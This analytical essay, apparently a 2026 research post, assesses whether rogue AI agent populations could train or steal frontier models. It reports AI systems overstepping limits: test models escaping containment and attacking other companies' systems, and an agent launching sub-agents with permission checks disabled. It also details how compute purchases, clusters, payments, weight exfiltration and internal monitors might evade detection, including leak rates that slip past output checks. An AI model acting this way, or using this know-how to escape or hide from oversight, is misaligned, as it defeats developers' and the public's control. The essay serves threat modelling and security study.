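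Growth has since fallen behind the earlier trend. If the record had kept growing 20-fold a year, it would have risen from Covenant-72B's 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP in March 2026 to more than 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by December.

Matching today's frontier has also turned out to require less compute than Epoch AI assumed. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so some frontier models used at most about 200 times as much compute as the Covenant-72B run, rather than 1,000 times. A network as powerful as Folding@home at its peak could do 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in under five months, if its machines were suited to training and lost no efficiency by being scattered. But matching those models would also require Anthropic's unpublished methods. Agents also couldn't count on hundreds of thousands of volunteers, so they would have to pay for or hijack most of the machines.

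### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

In pretraining, each site updates its own copy of the weights, and the sites must keep reconciling their copies. Much of the work in reinforcement learning doesn't require this, because each attempt at a problem is independent of the others. Scattered machines can generate the attempts and send them to a central group of chips, which scores them and updates the weights.

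The 800 million tokens of attempts in the earlier example would come to only about 3 gigabytes of text. But the central group also has to send out new weights, which take up 64 gigabytes for a 32-billion-weight model and take 17 minutes to send at 500 megabits a second. Machines can keep working in the meantime, because the method tolerates attempts from a model version a few updates old. Epoch AI says a lag of two to five updates is common.

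Generating text also takes less memory than training. A 32-billion-weight model needs 64 gigabytes plus some working space to generate text, which fits on one 80-gigabyte chip, while training all its weights takes about 512 gigabytes. Moving data slows generation, so generation takes up a large share of the total chip time. Scattered machines can do nearly all of this generation. They can also do nearly all the work of writing synthetic training data, which Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* also describes as easier to divide up than pretraining.

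The largest example is INTELLECT-2, from the company Prime Intellect. More than 800 scattered machines generated attempts used to further train a 32-billion-weight model that Alibaba had already trained. They used four times as much computation as the machines that updated the weights.

A population of agents on single chips could use this method to improve an open-weight model without first gathering a large cluster. INTELLECT-2 is good evidence that reinforcement learning can run across scattered machines, but weaker evidence that the training improves the model. Kryś and colleagues report that in later tests INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though the cause may be the reinforcement learning itself rather than spreading it across sites. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2's successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

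## How visible a large training cluster is

Training in one building is faster and cheaper than training across hundreds of sites, but it puts 29,000 chips where somebody might notice them. An observer might detect the building, the purchase of the chips, the payments for them or the type of work they do. Different people can see each of these, and hardly any of those people are looking for AI agents.

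### Forty megawatts

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. According to Epoch AI, a data centre's total draw is roughly twice that of its chips, because the rest of each server, the network and the cooling also need power. That makes about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, so 29,000 of them draw 40.6 megawatts.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for studying data centres allows a more detailed estimate. A server of eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip. Adding 14% for switches and other equipment gives 41 megawatts for the computing hardware. Cooling and electrical losses can add another 40% at peak, so the site might need a connection of nearly 60 megawatts for the hottest days of the year.

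The table compares this with other sites. The 2026 totals come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), and the two older records come from Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*. The figure for one building at Abilene includes cooling.

| Site | Power |
|---|---|
| A room with 100 H100s | 0.14 MW |
| Summit, the largest AI supercomputer in January 2019 | 13 MW |
| 29,000 H100s | 41 MW |
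| One building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas | 147 MW |
| Colossus, the largest in mid-2025 | 280 MW |
| All of Stargate Abilene, November 2026 | 824 MW |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 946 MW |
| Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, November 2026 | 1,037 MW |

A 41-megawatt cluster would have been the biggest in the world in 2019, but it would now have 4% of the power of the largest site. A load of this size is not unusual outside AI either. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) quotes a landlord who leased 35 megawatts to a single company in 2016, and an aluminium smelter in Bahrain draws 1.6 gigawatts, about 40 times as much as the cluster.

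A room with 100 chips draws about as much power as 110 American households. It would fit in an ordinary commercial building, but would take 79 years to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run.

### The building

Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory in satellite images: cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They found the buildings and recognised them by their resemblance to those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

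Analysts can also estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, measured the fans at 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit for the site implies almost exactly the same capacity. Epoch AI estimates that its error is less than a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases. The error can be much larger when researchers misidentify the equipment, as they did at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, where their first estimate was an impossible 1.5 gigawatts.

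Local permits provide some of the missing information. Backup generators burn diesel, so data center operators usually need an air-quality permit, which lists the number and size of the generators. Some applications also include blueprints and the owner's name. But councils differ in what they publish, and many countries publish less than the United States does.

Public tracking of AI data centers has improved quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) drew on public data about 500 systems, which made up 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced a database that covered 13 large sites in late 2025, with about 15% of the world's AI computing power. By 3 December 2026 that share had risen to an estimated 46%, though it could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. The database also includes some smaller sites abroad, such as one in Inner Mongolia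 where, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

A 41-megawatt site in the United States would normally be too small for this database, which includes American sites of roughly 100 megawatts or more at full size. If the world has nearly 50 million H100-equivalents, the 54% missing from the database could fill about 900 clusters of 29,000 H100s. Commercial researchers cover more of the small sites. For example, the consultancy SemiAnalysis sells a database of 5,000 facilities, which it compiles from property records, permits and power use.

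The people who buy such data mostly want to know where the industry is investing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests using satellite images to verify future international agreements on AI, which would give somebody a reason to look for undeclared sites.

An electricity company can notice a large cluster without satellites, because it meters the load, knows the address and has a contract with a named customer. It also checks whether a big new customer can pay, since it may have to build expensive equipment that nobody else would use. According to Epoch AI's study of decentralised training, requests for connections above 200 megawatts take more than 55 months to process. A 60-megawatt request would probably be quicker, but even a year's wait is long for agents trying to reach today's frontier.

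A population of agents that rents its chips wouldn't need a new building or a new connection, so satellite images would show the same cloud data centre as before. Epoch AI often can't tell who uses a site, even when it has measured the site well, because the rental agreements are secret.

### The purchase

At $25,000 a chip, 29,000 H100s cost $725 million, not counting the servers and the building. The manufacturer knows who bought them, but the first buyer is often a server assembler that resells them. To find the final owner, an investigator would have to collect records from each company in between.

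The public sees much less. Epoch AI estimates chip ownership from company accounts, analysts' reports and press coverage. Its estimates put a significant minority of chips in an "Other" category and leave out smuggled chips. A purchase of this size would be too small to show up in the totals.

Export-control officials take the most interest in individual chip sales, because they are trying to keep chips out of China. Their record is mixed. Investigators caught Alan Hao Hsu, but only after he had been dealing for seven months, and the trade through Malaysia appears to have been many times larger than his. Sales within the United States get less attention because they need no export licence.

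Researchers have proposed several versions of a chip registry, which would record who owns each chip and require an update at every resale. A registry would make it much easier to find out who had accumulated 29,000 chips, but if a front company signed for them, the registry would list that company, and somebody would still have to investigate what it did.

Location verification would check whether a chip is where it is supposed to be. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Light travels through optical fibre at about 5 microseconds per kilometre. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. This is precise enough to catch many chips that have left the country, but it would not flag a cluster in Ohio that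 was supposed to be there.

### The payments

Renting the cluster for 100 days at the November price would cost about $2.1 million a day. A cloud company's bank would not find payments of that size unusual, but the customer's bank might if the customer was a new firm with no products and an unclear source of income.

American banks have to report suspicious transactions to the Treasury's financial crimes unit, which received about 4.6 million such reports in the 2023 fiscal year. Investigators can't follow up on most of them promptly. The reports are more useful once they have a name to search for.

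Cryptocurrency can be easier to trace than bank transfers because anyone can read the public ledger. The FBI publicly blamed North Korea within five days of the Bybit theft. Less than two weeks after the theft, Bybit's chief executive said that 77% of the money was still traceable but only 3% had been frozen.

Including the experiments that precede the final run, the agents' total bill could reach $2.2 billion. They would have to maintain a convincing business front for a year or more, through many invoices and probably at least one audit.

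### The work

Cloud companies are in the best position to tell training from other work. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that they collect data on customers' chip use and network traffic, and know who is renting large numbers of chips. A large training run keeps thousands of chips at a steady load for months, constantly exchanging data, while chips that serve a model to customers get busier in the daytime.

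Even if a provider recognises a training run, the run isn't suspicious in itself, because training is one of the main reasons people rent thousands of chips. The provider would need to find out whether the customer was who it claimed to be, mostly by checking paperwork and talking to the customer.

Providers also don't routinely share information with each other. Kryś and colleagues warned in 2025 that a customer could split a training run between several providers, which would be hard to detect unless the providers shared information. They also thought that work on identity checks and workload monitoring was progressing too slowly to deal with the risk.

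Even well-known laboratories have only begun to explain publicly how they use their chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a voluntary snapshot of how the company divides its computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies make such disclosures regularly and that an independent auditor check them. Such an audit could show whether a laboratory was secretly training a model, but it would not cover a customer nobody had thought to audit.

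### Rules in force and proposals

Most existing rules concern the amount of computation used to train a model, rather than the number of chips someone owns.

| Measure | What it applies to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP that a provider puts on the EU market | Duties have applied since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP | In force since January 2026 |
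| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Enacted |
| Illinois's frontier AI law | Developers of the most powerful models | Enacted |
| US identity checks for cloud customers | Foreign customers | Proposed in January 2024, not final by mid-2025 |
| Location verification (US Chip Security Act) | Export-controlled chips | Bill introduced in May 2025 |
| Chip registry | Owners of AI chips | Proposal |
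| Audited disclosure of computing use | AI companies | Proposed in November 2026 |

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as rules about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Because the laws depend on developers identifying themselves, they wouldn't help anyone find a population of agents that broke the law.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) reports that California is still working out the details of its AI safety law, including which companies it should cover. The law did not apply to OpenAI's incident at Hugging Face, even though OpenAI is a known company and disclosed the attack itself (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

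An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have done more to expose an unknown developer. It would have required operators of large clusters to identify any customer renting enough computing power to train a model the bill covered, and to assess whether the customer intended to train one. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024, and SB 53 left this requirement out.

Two federal measures are also gone. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. The cluster threshold equals about 50,000 H100s at their rated 8-bit speed, so a cluster of 29,000 would have been below it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that also used a 10²⁶ threshold, lasted until May 2025, when the government said it would rescind the rule.

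Large training runs are becoming common, so an unexplained one is less likely to stand out just because it exceeds a threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

### Whether the spending would give the agents away

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments could regulate computing power, told Transformer that anyone was unlikely to build a frontier-scale training cluster in secret. They argued that only about a dozen companies own enough data centres, so governments have few to watch. Anyone else would need money, sites and scarce chips, and would attract attention while acquiring them. This suggests that a criminal organisation able to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on computing would reveal itself by doing so.

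The argument is strong for the gigawatt sites that analysts then expected frontier training to need, but weaker for a 41-megawatt cluster. At the end of 2025, the chips outside the five largest hyperscalers could already fill 200 such clusters, and many lawful companies build or rent sites of this size. A utility or landlord dealing with one more such company would have no particular reason to call the police.

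The customer can attract attention even when the site does not. A company renting 41 megawatts normally has investors, executives with a work history, and products that people have heard of. A front company would have to supply all of these or explain why it had none, and it would have to satisfy a bank, a cloud provider and probably an insurer. Agents with a rich human backer could do this much more easily than agents whose money came from fraud.

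The main obstacle to finding an unlawful cluster among lawful ones is that no authority has a list of clusters of about this size or the job of checking them. The number of lawful clusters matters less. If there were 900, and a simple check of the customer's background wrongly flagged 5% of them, a small team could investigate the 45 false alarms in a few weeks.

Longer training runs are also more likely to be exposed. If the agents had a 5% chance of exposure each week, they would have about an even chance of finishing a 100-day run, but a 7% chance of lasting a full year. The 5% is a guess, and it would be much lower if nobody was looking. To keep the agents from getting the model, exposure has to come before the run ends. Police who arrived a day later could seize the chips, but the agents could already have copied the model elsewhere, since a trillion-weight model compressed to 500 gigabytes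 takes about an hour to copy over a gigabit connection.

I think spending on a large training cluster would probably expose a population of AI agents that had to build its business from nothing, mainly because the agents would have to satisfy so many people for so long. This depends on training continuing to require a large amount of computing.

### Less computing, less to see

Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP started an argument about monitoring. One commenter, backslashN, called it really bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying who has computing power. One such proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. If a frontier model needs less computing power than Plan A's designers thought, inspectors would have to watch more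 clusters. Another commenter concluded that covert projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause in AI development could not last as long.

Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. Nesov still estimates that matching Fable 5 would take 10²⁶ FLOP, even with the newest methods, and that Fable 5.2 would take more. Nesov guesses that the larger model Anthropic plans to start training in January 2027 will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

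These figures make a large difference to what an observer could see. The table assumes H100s at the usual 40% utilisation for 100 days.

| Training run | H100s | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU threshold | 2,900 | 4 MW |
| 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a possible cheap frontier model | 8,800 | 12 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 41 MW |
| 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, Nesov's guess for 2027 | 435,000 | 610 MW |

Newer chips would need less power for the same work, but the proportions would be similar. A population of agents with Anthropic's unpublished methods might need only a site far too small to appear in public databases to match an efficient 2026 model. Matching the 2027 model while it was still the frontier would require one of the world's largest sites, which would be nearly impossible to keep secret.

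Regulators could lower the thresholds. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the American threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP. That would cover more developers, but regulators would also have to look for 4-megawatt clusters, which are much more common than larger ones. FLOP counts are also becoming a poorer guide to capability. When legislators drafted the EU's rule, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training computation, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now get much of their improvement from distillation, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and existing rules often don't count all the computation involved.

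Kaplan would rather track several measures of what finished models can do, and have independent evaluators test those models inside the laboratories. This addresses the problem of a strong model that took little computing to train. But it requires the developer to let the evaluators in, so it can't replace checks on who is renting the chips.

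## Stealing frontier weights compared with training a new model

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so agents that stole a frontier model wouldn't need a 41-megawatt cluster. But to steal it, they would have to get past the security of a company that expects attempted theft. No group of people is publicly known to have taken the weights of a closed frontier model.

### A ten-terabyte example

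AI labs rarely publish the size of their best models, so a comparison has to start from a guess. In 2024 a commenter on an AI safety forum assumed 10 terabytes, which is 10 trillion weights at one byte each. Copying them at 1 gigabyte per second would take about 2 hours and 47 minutes.

The thief then needs enough memory to run the model. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, so 16 servers could barely hold the weights, and 20 servers (160 chips) would leave some working space. Renting them for a year costs $2.8 million at $2 an hour per chip, or $4.1 million at the November 2026 price. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would roughly halve the bill but somewhat reduce the model's quality.

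A scheme the size of Christina Chapman's laptop farm, which brought in $5.7 million a year, could keep a stolen frontier model running. The chips would draw about 0.2 megawatts and could be in different buildings. On the forum estimate, servers joined by links of 1 gigabyte a second could together process perhaps 15,000 tokens a second, enough for 300 agents at 50 tokens a second each. At the $2 rent, this would cost about $6 per million tokens. Ornn's higher figure for a popular open model was $0.64 per million tokens, so a population of agents would probably save the stolen model for its hardest work.

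| | Stealing the weights | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Unknown for the break-in, then $2.8 million to $4.1 million a year to run the model | $207 million for the final run, perhaps $2.2 billion with research |
| Time | Unknown for the break-in, then under three hours to copy at full speed | 100 days for the final run, plus months of experiments |
| Hardware | About 160 H100s | About 29,000 H100s, then enough to run the result |
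| Skill | Defeating a laboratory's security, then running an unfamiliar model | Frontier AI research and engineering |
| Chance of discovery | High during the break-in, lower once the copy is elsewhere | Moderate every week for months |
| What the agents end up with | One model, as it was on the day of the theft | A model, plus the code, data and experience to make another |

The two unknowns in the table matter more than any of the numbers. Agents can work out that they can't afford training, but nobody can say what a successful theft would cost, and sufficiently weak agents couldn't pull one off with any budget.

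### What the weights leave out

A file of weights contains the result of training but very little about how to repeat it. The thief doesn't get the training code, the scoring programs for reinforcement learning or the records of failed experiments. Stealing the training text too would mean copying far more data. At about four bytes a token, 42 trillion tokens take up 170 terabytes, 17 times as much as the weights.

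The methods are smaller than the weights but more scattered. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group on AI security, pointed out in the 2025 talk *Security* that an important secret may be only a few lines of code. A RAND report on protecting algorithmic insights describes them as harder to protect than weights because they are widely distributed, and notes that they can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. So a thief who wanted to train successors would have to steal several things from different places.

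Weights on their own are still very useful. Agents could fine-tune the model, including to remove its safety training. They could also use its full output probabilities to distil it into a smaller model that runs on one chip.

Getting a stolen model running might be difficult. Claude Opus 4 nearly always failed at this stage in Palisade's tests, even with an open-weight model that had public instructions. A stolen closed model comes without instructions, and the developer may have written its own software to spread the model over 20 servers. Newer frontier models are much better at this kind of work, though a modest agent would find it harder.

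A stolen model would also match the laboratory's best only until the laboratory finished its next one. Until then, the relative claim would hold for each copy, though not necessarily for the number of copies. Open-weight models catch up within months, so stealing a model that was already on sale would give the agents only a short lead over anyone who waited to download an open one. Stealing an unreleased model would give them a longer lead. To keep up with the laboratories, the agents would have to keep stealing new models, even though the companies might have detected the first theft.

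### Security levels and who meets them

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), published for the research organisation RAND, provides the usual scale for a laboratory's defences. It identifies 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to a summary of the same title from Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report also defines five security levels, which *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) restates roughly as follows.

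| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Most professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state-level hackers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the best of them |

In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few had perhaps started on SL4, and that some were much further behind. About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on how companies protect their internal models, put frontier companies at about SL3. Both estimates are informed impressions rather than audits, and neither rates companies individually.

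Anthropic has published the most detail about how it protects its weights. In May 2025 it introduced measures meant to protect them against non-state attackers. Its February 2026 risk report lists ten controls. For example, a second employee has to approve access to weights, staff devices run only approved software, and privileged users have to log in again every hour.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of the company's next report, lists criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies as attackers within the scope of Anthropic's defenses. Sophisticated insiders and states using new chains of attacks are out of scope, and Anthropic doesn't expect to stop them. It says that no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard of defending against such attackers.

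People disagree about whether Anthropic meets even the lower bar. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that "corporate espionage teams" must include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose clouds serve Anthropic's models. An Anthropic employee replied that, as far as they knew, the company was well protected against every group it had listed. Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic understandably keeps the details of its defences private.

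*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of requirements for the top level that laboratories could meet by 2028 or 2029. It assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Laboratories would keep weights in enclosures with almost no other software, on a network with no connection to the outside world. Chips would receive the weights in encrypted form and decrypt them internally, so a stolen file would be useless without the keys.

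Laboratories may not be willing to work this way. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap records that by May 2026 the company doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much productivity isolation would lose, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It aims to complete most of a long list of other security improvements by July 2027. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy says these public goals are "not hard commitments".

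### Slowing the copy down

Weights are much larger than almost anything else that needs to leave a secure system, so limiting the rate of outgoing data slows a thief more than it slows the staff. A limit of 10 megabytes a second increases the time needed to copy the 10-terabyte model from three hours to 12 days, and a limit of 1 megabyte a second increases it to 116 days.

Anthropic has such limits, but *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that it enforces them in the network, while SL4 calls for enforcement in hardware. An attacker who controls the network can't change a physical limit. Thiergart and colleagues want a limit that would hold even if every other defence failed. It would make training across several sites harder, because that requires moving a great deal of data between them. They suggest carrying large transfers on encrypted disks, but admit that this may rule out such training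 altogether.

A laboratory that sells its model's answers can't cut its outgoing traffic to nearly nothing. Rinberg and colleagues therefore studied how to stop a compromised server from hiding pieces of the weights in ordinary text. A language model chooses each token partly at random, starting from a number called a seed. A separate, trusted computer with the same weights and seed can repeat the calculation and should nearly always get the same token. Results differ slightly even between uncompromised machines, so the checker measures how unlikely each token is instead of requiring an exact match.

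On a model with 30 billion weights, the check cut the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic. At that rate, with about a terabyte of traffic a day, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one, and stealing a 10-terabyte model would take over five years. A free open-weight model would probably have caught up by then. The check doesn't stop thieves who get the weights out another way, and it works only if they don't also control the trusted computer.

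*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) makes the check more practical by letting an operator look at the result after every response, indefinitely, while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit. The method quickly caught every simulated thief who didn't know the seed, but some who knew it escaped detection for at least 250 responses by sending only a few hundredths of a bit per token.

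Leaking the 10-terabyte model at 0.03 bits per token would take 2.7 × 10¹⁵ tokens. A thousand groups of servers, each producing 15,000 tokens a second, would need more than five years to produce that many. Leaking a 32-character password would take fewer than 9,000 tokens, which one group produces in under a second. So output checks can protect the weights much better than they can protect the passwords that give access to them.

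Anthropic has a prototype that checks whether its production answers come from the expected weights. The company also signs all its internal token traffic, which has so far revealed one harmless fault.

### What thieves have taken so far

Several models have leaked, and frontier companies have lost secrets, but no public case combines the two.

| Date | What got out | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
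| October 2022 | Image models and code from NovelAI, a small company | An unidentified intruder |
| March 2023 | Weights of Meta's first LLaMA models | Unidentified, during a release limited to researchers |
| 2023 | Private information about OpenAI's technology | A hacker who got into its internal messages |
| January 2024 | An older model from the French company Mistral | An employee of a customer with early access |
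| 2024 (charges) | More than 500 Google documents about AI chips | A Google engineer |
| March 2026 | Source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool | Anthropic, by mistake |
| April 2026 | Use of Claude Mythos Preview, but not its weights | Contractors at data-labelling companies |
| July 2026 | Internal datasets and credentials from Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents |

The developers of LLaMA and Mistral had already shared the weights outside their companies before they leaked. NovelAI is the only one of these companies that lost weights to an intruder, and it was far smaller than a frontier laboratory. People who already had some legitimate access were responsible for the Google, Mistral and Mythos cases, and probably for LLaMA. Agents trying to steal a model may therefore benefit more from a helpful employee or contractor than from extra hacking skill.

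The Mythos case came closest to reaching a frontier laboratory's most valuable asset. The contractors found a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key that let them use the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and that nobody took weights or breached its core networks. But the key had worked for about two weeks. Thieves with similar access to the weights could copy 10 terabytes in that time, even at 10 megabytes a second, so a fast response would help only if the company noticed before they finished.

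A successful theft might also stay secret. In 2024 The Washington Times reported that a security official at one laboratory wasn't worried about Chinese theft, because no Chinese model resembling the laboratory's own had appeared. The consultancy Gladstone AI's staff, who recounted this, were baffled that the official expected thieves to reveal what they had stolen. A spy agency could use a stolen model for years without publishing anything, and so could a population of agents. Anthropic (2026) has proposed that the law treat unauthorised copying of a powerful model's weights as a critical safety incident, but a developer can only report a theft it knows about.

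### Whether modest agents could do it

If the laboratories are at SL3, they can probably stop a cybercrime syndicate, so weak agents would have to be better than a syndicate at stealing weights. The evidence that the agents are this capable is poor. The best single-chip model succeeded only a third of the time, even against Palisade's deliberately vulnerable machines.

Having many copies helps agents less in stealing frontier weights than in spreading to new machines. To spread, they can try thousands of machines and need only a few to be badly defended. But perhaps half a dozen companies have frontier models, and a failed attempt on one of them can alert it. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding and a 1 in 20 chance of causing the company to block that approach. If nobody noticed the attempts, 1,000 independent tries would give the agents a 63% chance of success. With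 detection, their chance of succeeding before the company blocks them is 0.001/(0.001 + 0.05), or about 2%, however many copies they have.

The agents can choose their target, so their chances depend on the least secure laboratory. Thiergart thought in 2025 that some laboratories were well below SL3. Anthropic's August report also gives reasons to expect theft to get harder to stop: developers keep adding chips from suppliers whose security varies, and attackers' skills are improving faster than defences. As developers tighten identity checks and make distillation harder, stealing the weights also becomes more attractive by comparison.

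AI hacking ability is improving quickly. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a British government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks were doubling at least every four months. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind in hacking, then by early 2027 the best of them should match the models that attacked Hugging Face. Models that fit on one chip might do so around the middle of that year, when Anthropic also aims to have finished most of its security improvements. But models with the same skill may not be able to repeat the attack, since some of the vulnerabilities it used will have been fixed and defenders will have better models too.

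Human help could improve the agents' odds of stealing weights more than another generation of models would. Anthropic excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers it expects to stop. It defines them as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access, and these are the people the agents would want to recruit. If a second person must approve access, the agents would have to recruit two insiders, or recruit one and deceive the other. Laboratory staff are also well paid and know what a stolen model could do, so recruiting one would be much harder than paying a stranger $25 to photograph a shopfront.

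On present evidence, a population of modest agents is unlikely to steal frontier weights unaided, but somewhat more likely to benefit from somebody else's theft. If a state or a disgruntled employee took a model and the file spread online, as LLaMA's weights did, the agents would need only the 160 chips. Everybody else would get the model too, including criminals who could outbid the agents for the hardware.

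### Agents that start inside a laboratory

Frontier companies already run large numbers of agents on their own networks, and an agent there faces fewer obstacles to stealing weights than one on a rented chip in another country. It may already hold valid credentials, and its traffic looks like other traffic on the network. Thiergart argues that laboratories should treat their own AI systems as a new kind of insider threat. The draft SL5 standard takes the same position, although its first version contains no measures specifically for misaligned models.

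Incidents in 2026 support this concern. Last Week in AI reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI reached the live internet during tests meant to contain them, and that models from three of the four developers attacked other companies' systems. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* says that OpenAI's models were loose for several days before the company realised, and that some of Anthropic's cases went back to April. OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment. Anthropic's models, however, had internet access from the start because a third party had misconfigured their environment, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

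*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an accident that is more informative about weight security. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off. Nobody was monitoring any of them, and the company found out only because one deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm it. The company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover everyone who uses such clusters.

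Where monitoring exists, it can cover only a small share of activity. Anthropic's main monitor checks a quarter of the most consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models use tools. At the 0.2% rate, if the monitor samples requests independently and flags every bad one it checks, an agent that made 100 suspicious requests while stealing weights would have an 18% chance of being caught, and one that made 1,000 would have an 86% chance.

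This makes theft from the inside the most plausible way to steal weights, but the agents best placed to attempt it are frontier models. A frontier model that copied its own weights to outside machines would become independent of its developer but no more capable. Weak models also work inside laboratories. Anthropic's February inventory lists small ones that classify requests and catch misuse, but they have narrow jobs and are much less capable than the company's main models. Weak agents outside a laboratory could get frontier weights from the inside only if a much stronger model decided to hand over its own or was tricked into it.

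## Why agents might decline to build a stronger successor

Agents that could train or steal a stronger model might still have a good reason not to. If the new model had different goals, it would compete with them for money and chips, and it would probably win. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that this gives an AI the same reason to fear a more capable AI that people have.

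### Salib's argument

The usual assumption is that an AI able to improve itself will do so, because greater capability helps with almost any goal. Salib replies with three premises that people use when they worry about AI. A highly capable system can have any goals at all. Almost any goal gives it reasons to gather resources and protect itself. And nobody knows how to give a system exactly the goals they intend, which is the alignment problem. An AI that builds a stronger AI is in the same position. ("Fear" is shorthand here, since the argument only needs the AI to act as if it were afraid.)

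A successor could work against the first AI even if it were given the same goal. If training rewarded the first AI for each paper clip it made, a successor with the same reward would get credit only for its own paper clips, and the two would compete for metal. Giving both a single shared reward doesn't solve this, because training often instils a goal that was only correlated with the reward. Salib cites an AI that learned to open chests with keys in a game where keys were scarce. In a version with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need. Because an AI can't find its actual goals among billions of weights, it can't be sure of passing them on, even if it copies the reward it was trained on.

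Salib then asks in what order an AI would gain the abilities to see this risk, improve itself and align a successor. Seeing the risk looks easiest, because most people can do it, and alignment looks hardest. An AI that gained the abilities in that order would stop improving itself until it had solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts that progress would level off for a time at roughly human ability, if the AIs had any influence over it.

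AI progress has not levelled off, and Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. This is only weak evidence against Salib's argument, because companies decide what their models work on. But models seem to do this kind of work with little prompting. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes asking an AI to train a language model from scratch. The AI did so after one short request, then tried a range of improvements when asked. The new model was far weaker than the AI that made it, so it posed no threat.

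Salib concludes only that self-improvement is "somewhat unlikely". A forum post, *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, goes further, claiming that no capable agent would willingly create a more powerful one that might not share its goals. People are a counterexample, since some who think advanced AI could be catastrophic are building it.

### Whether a modest agent has anything to protect

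Salib's argument applies only to an agent with goals that a successor could threaten. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that an agent working on a long task is best described as having its own goals, because no user knows or shares all of them. But an agent whose goal is to keep a business solvent could hand the business to a better model and count that as success.

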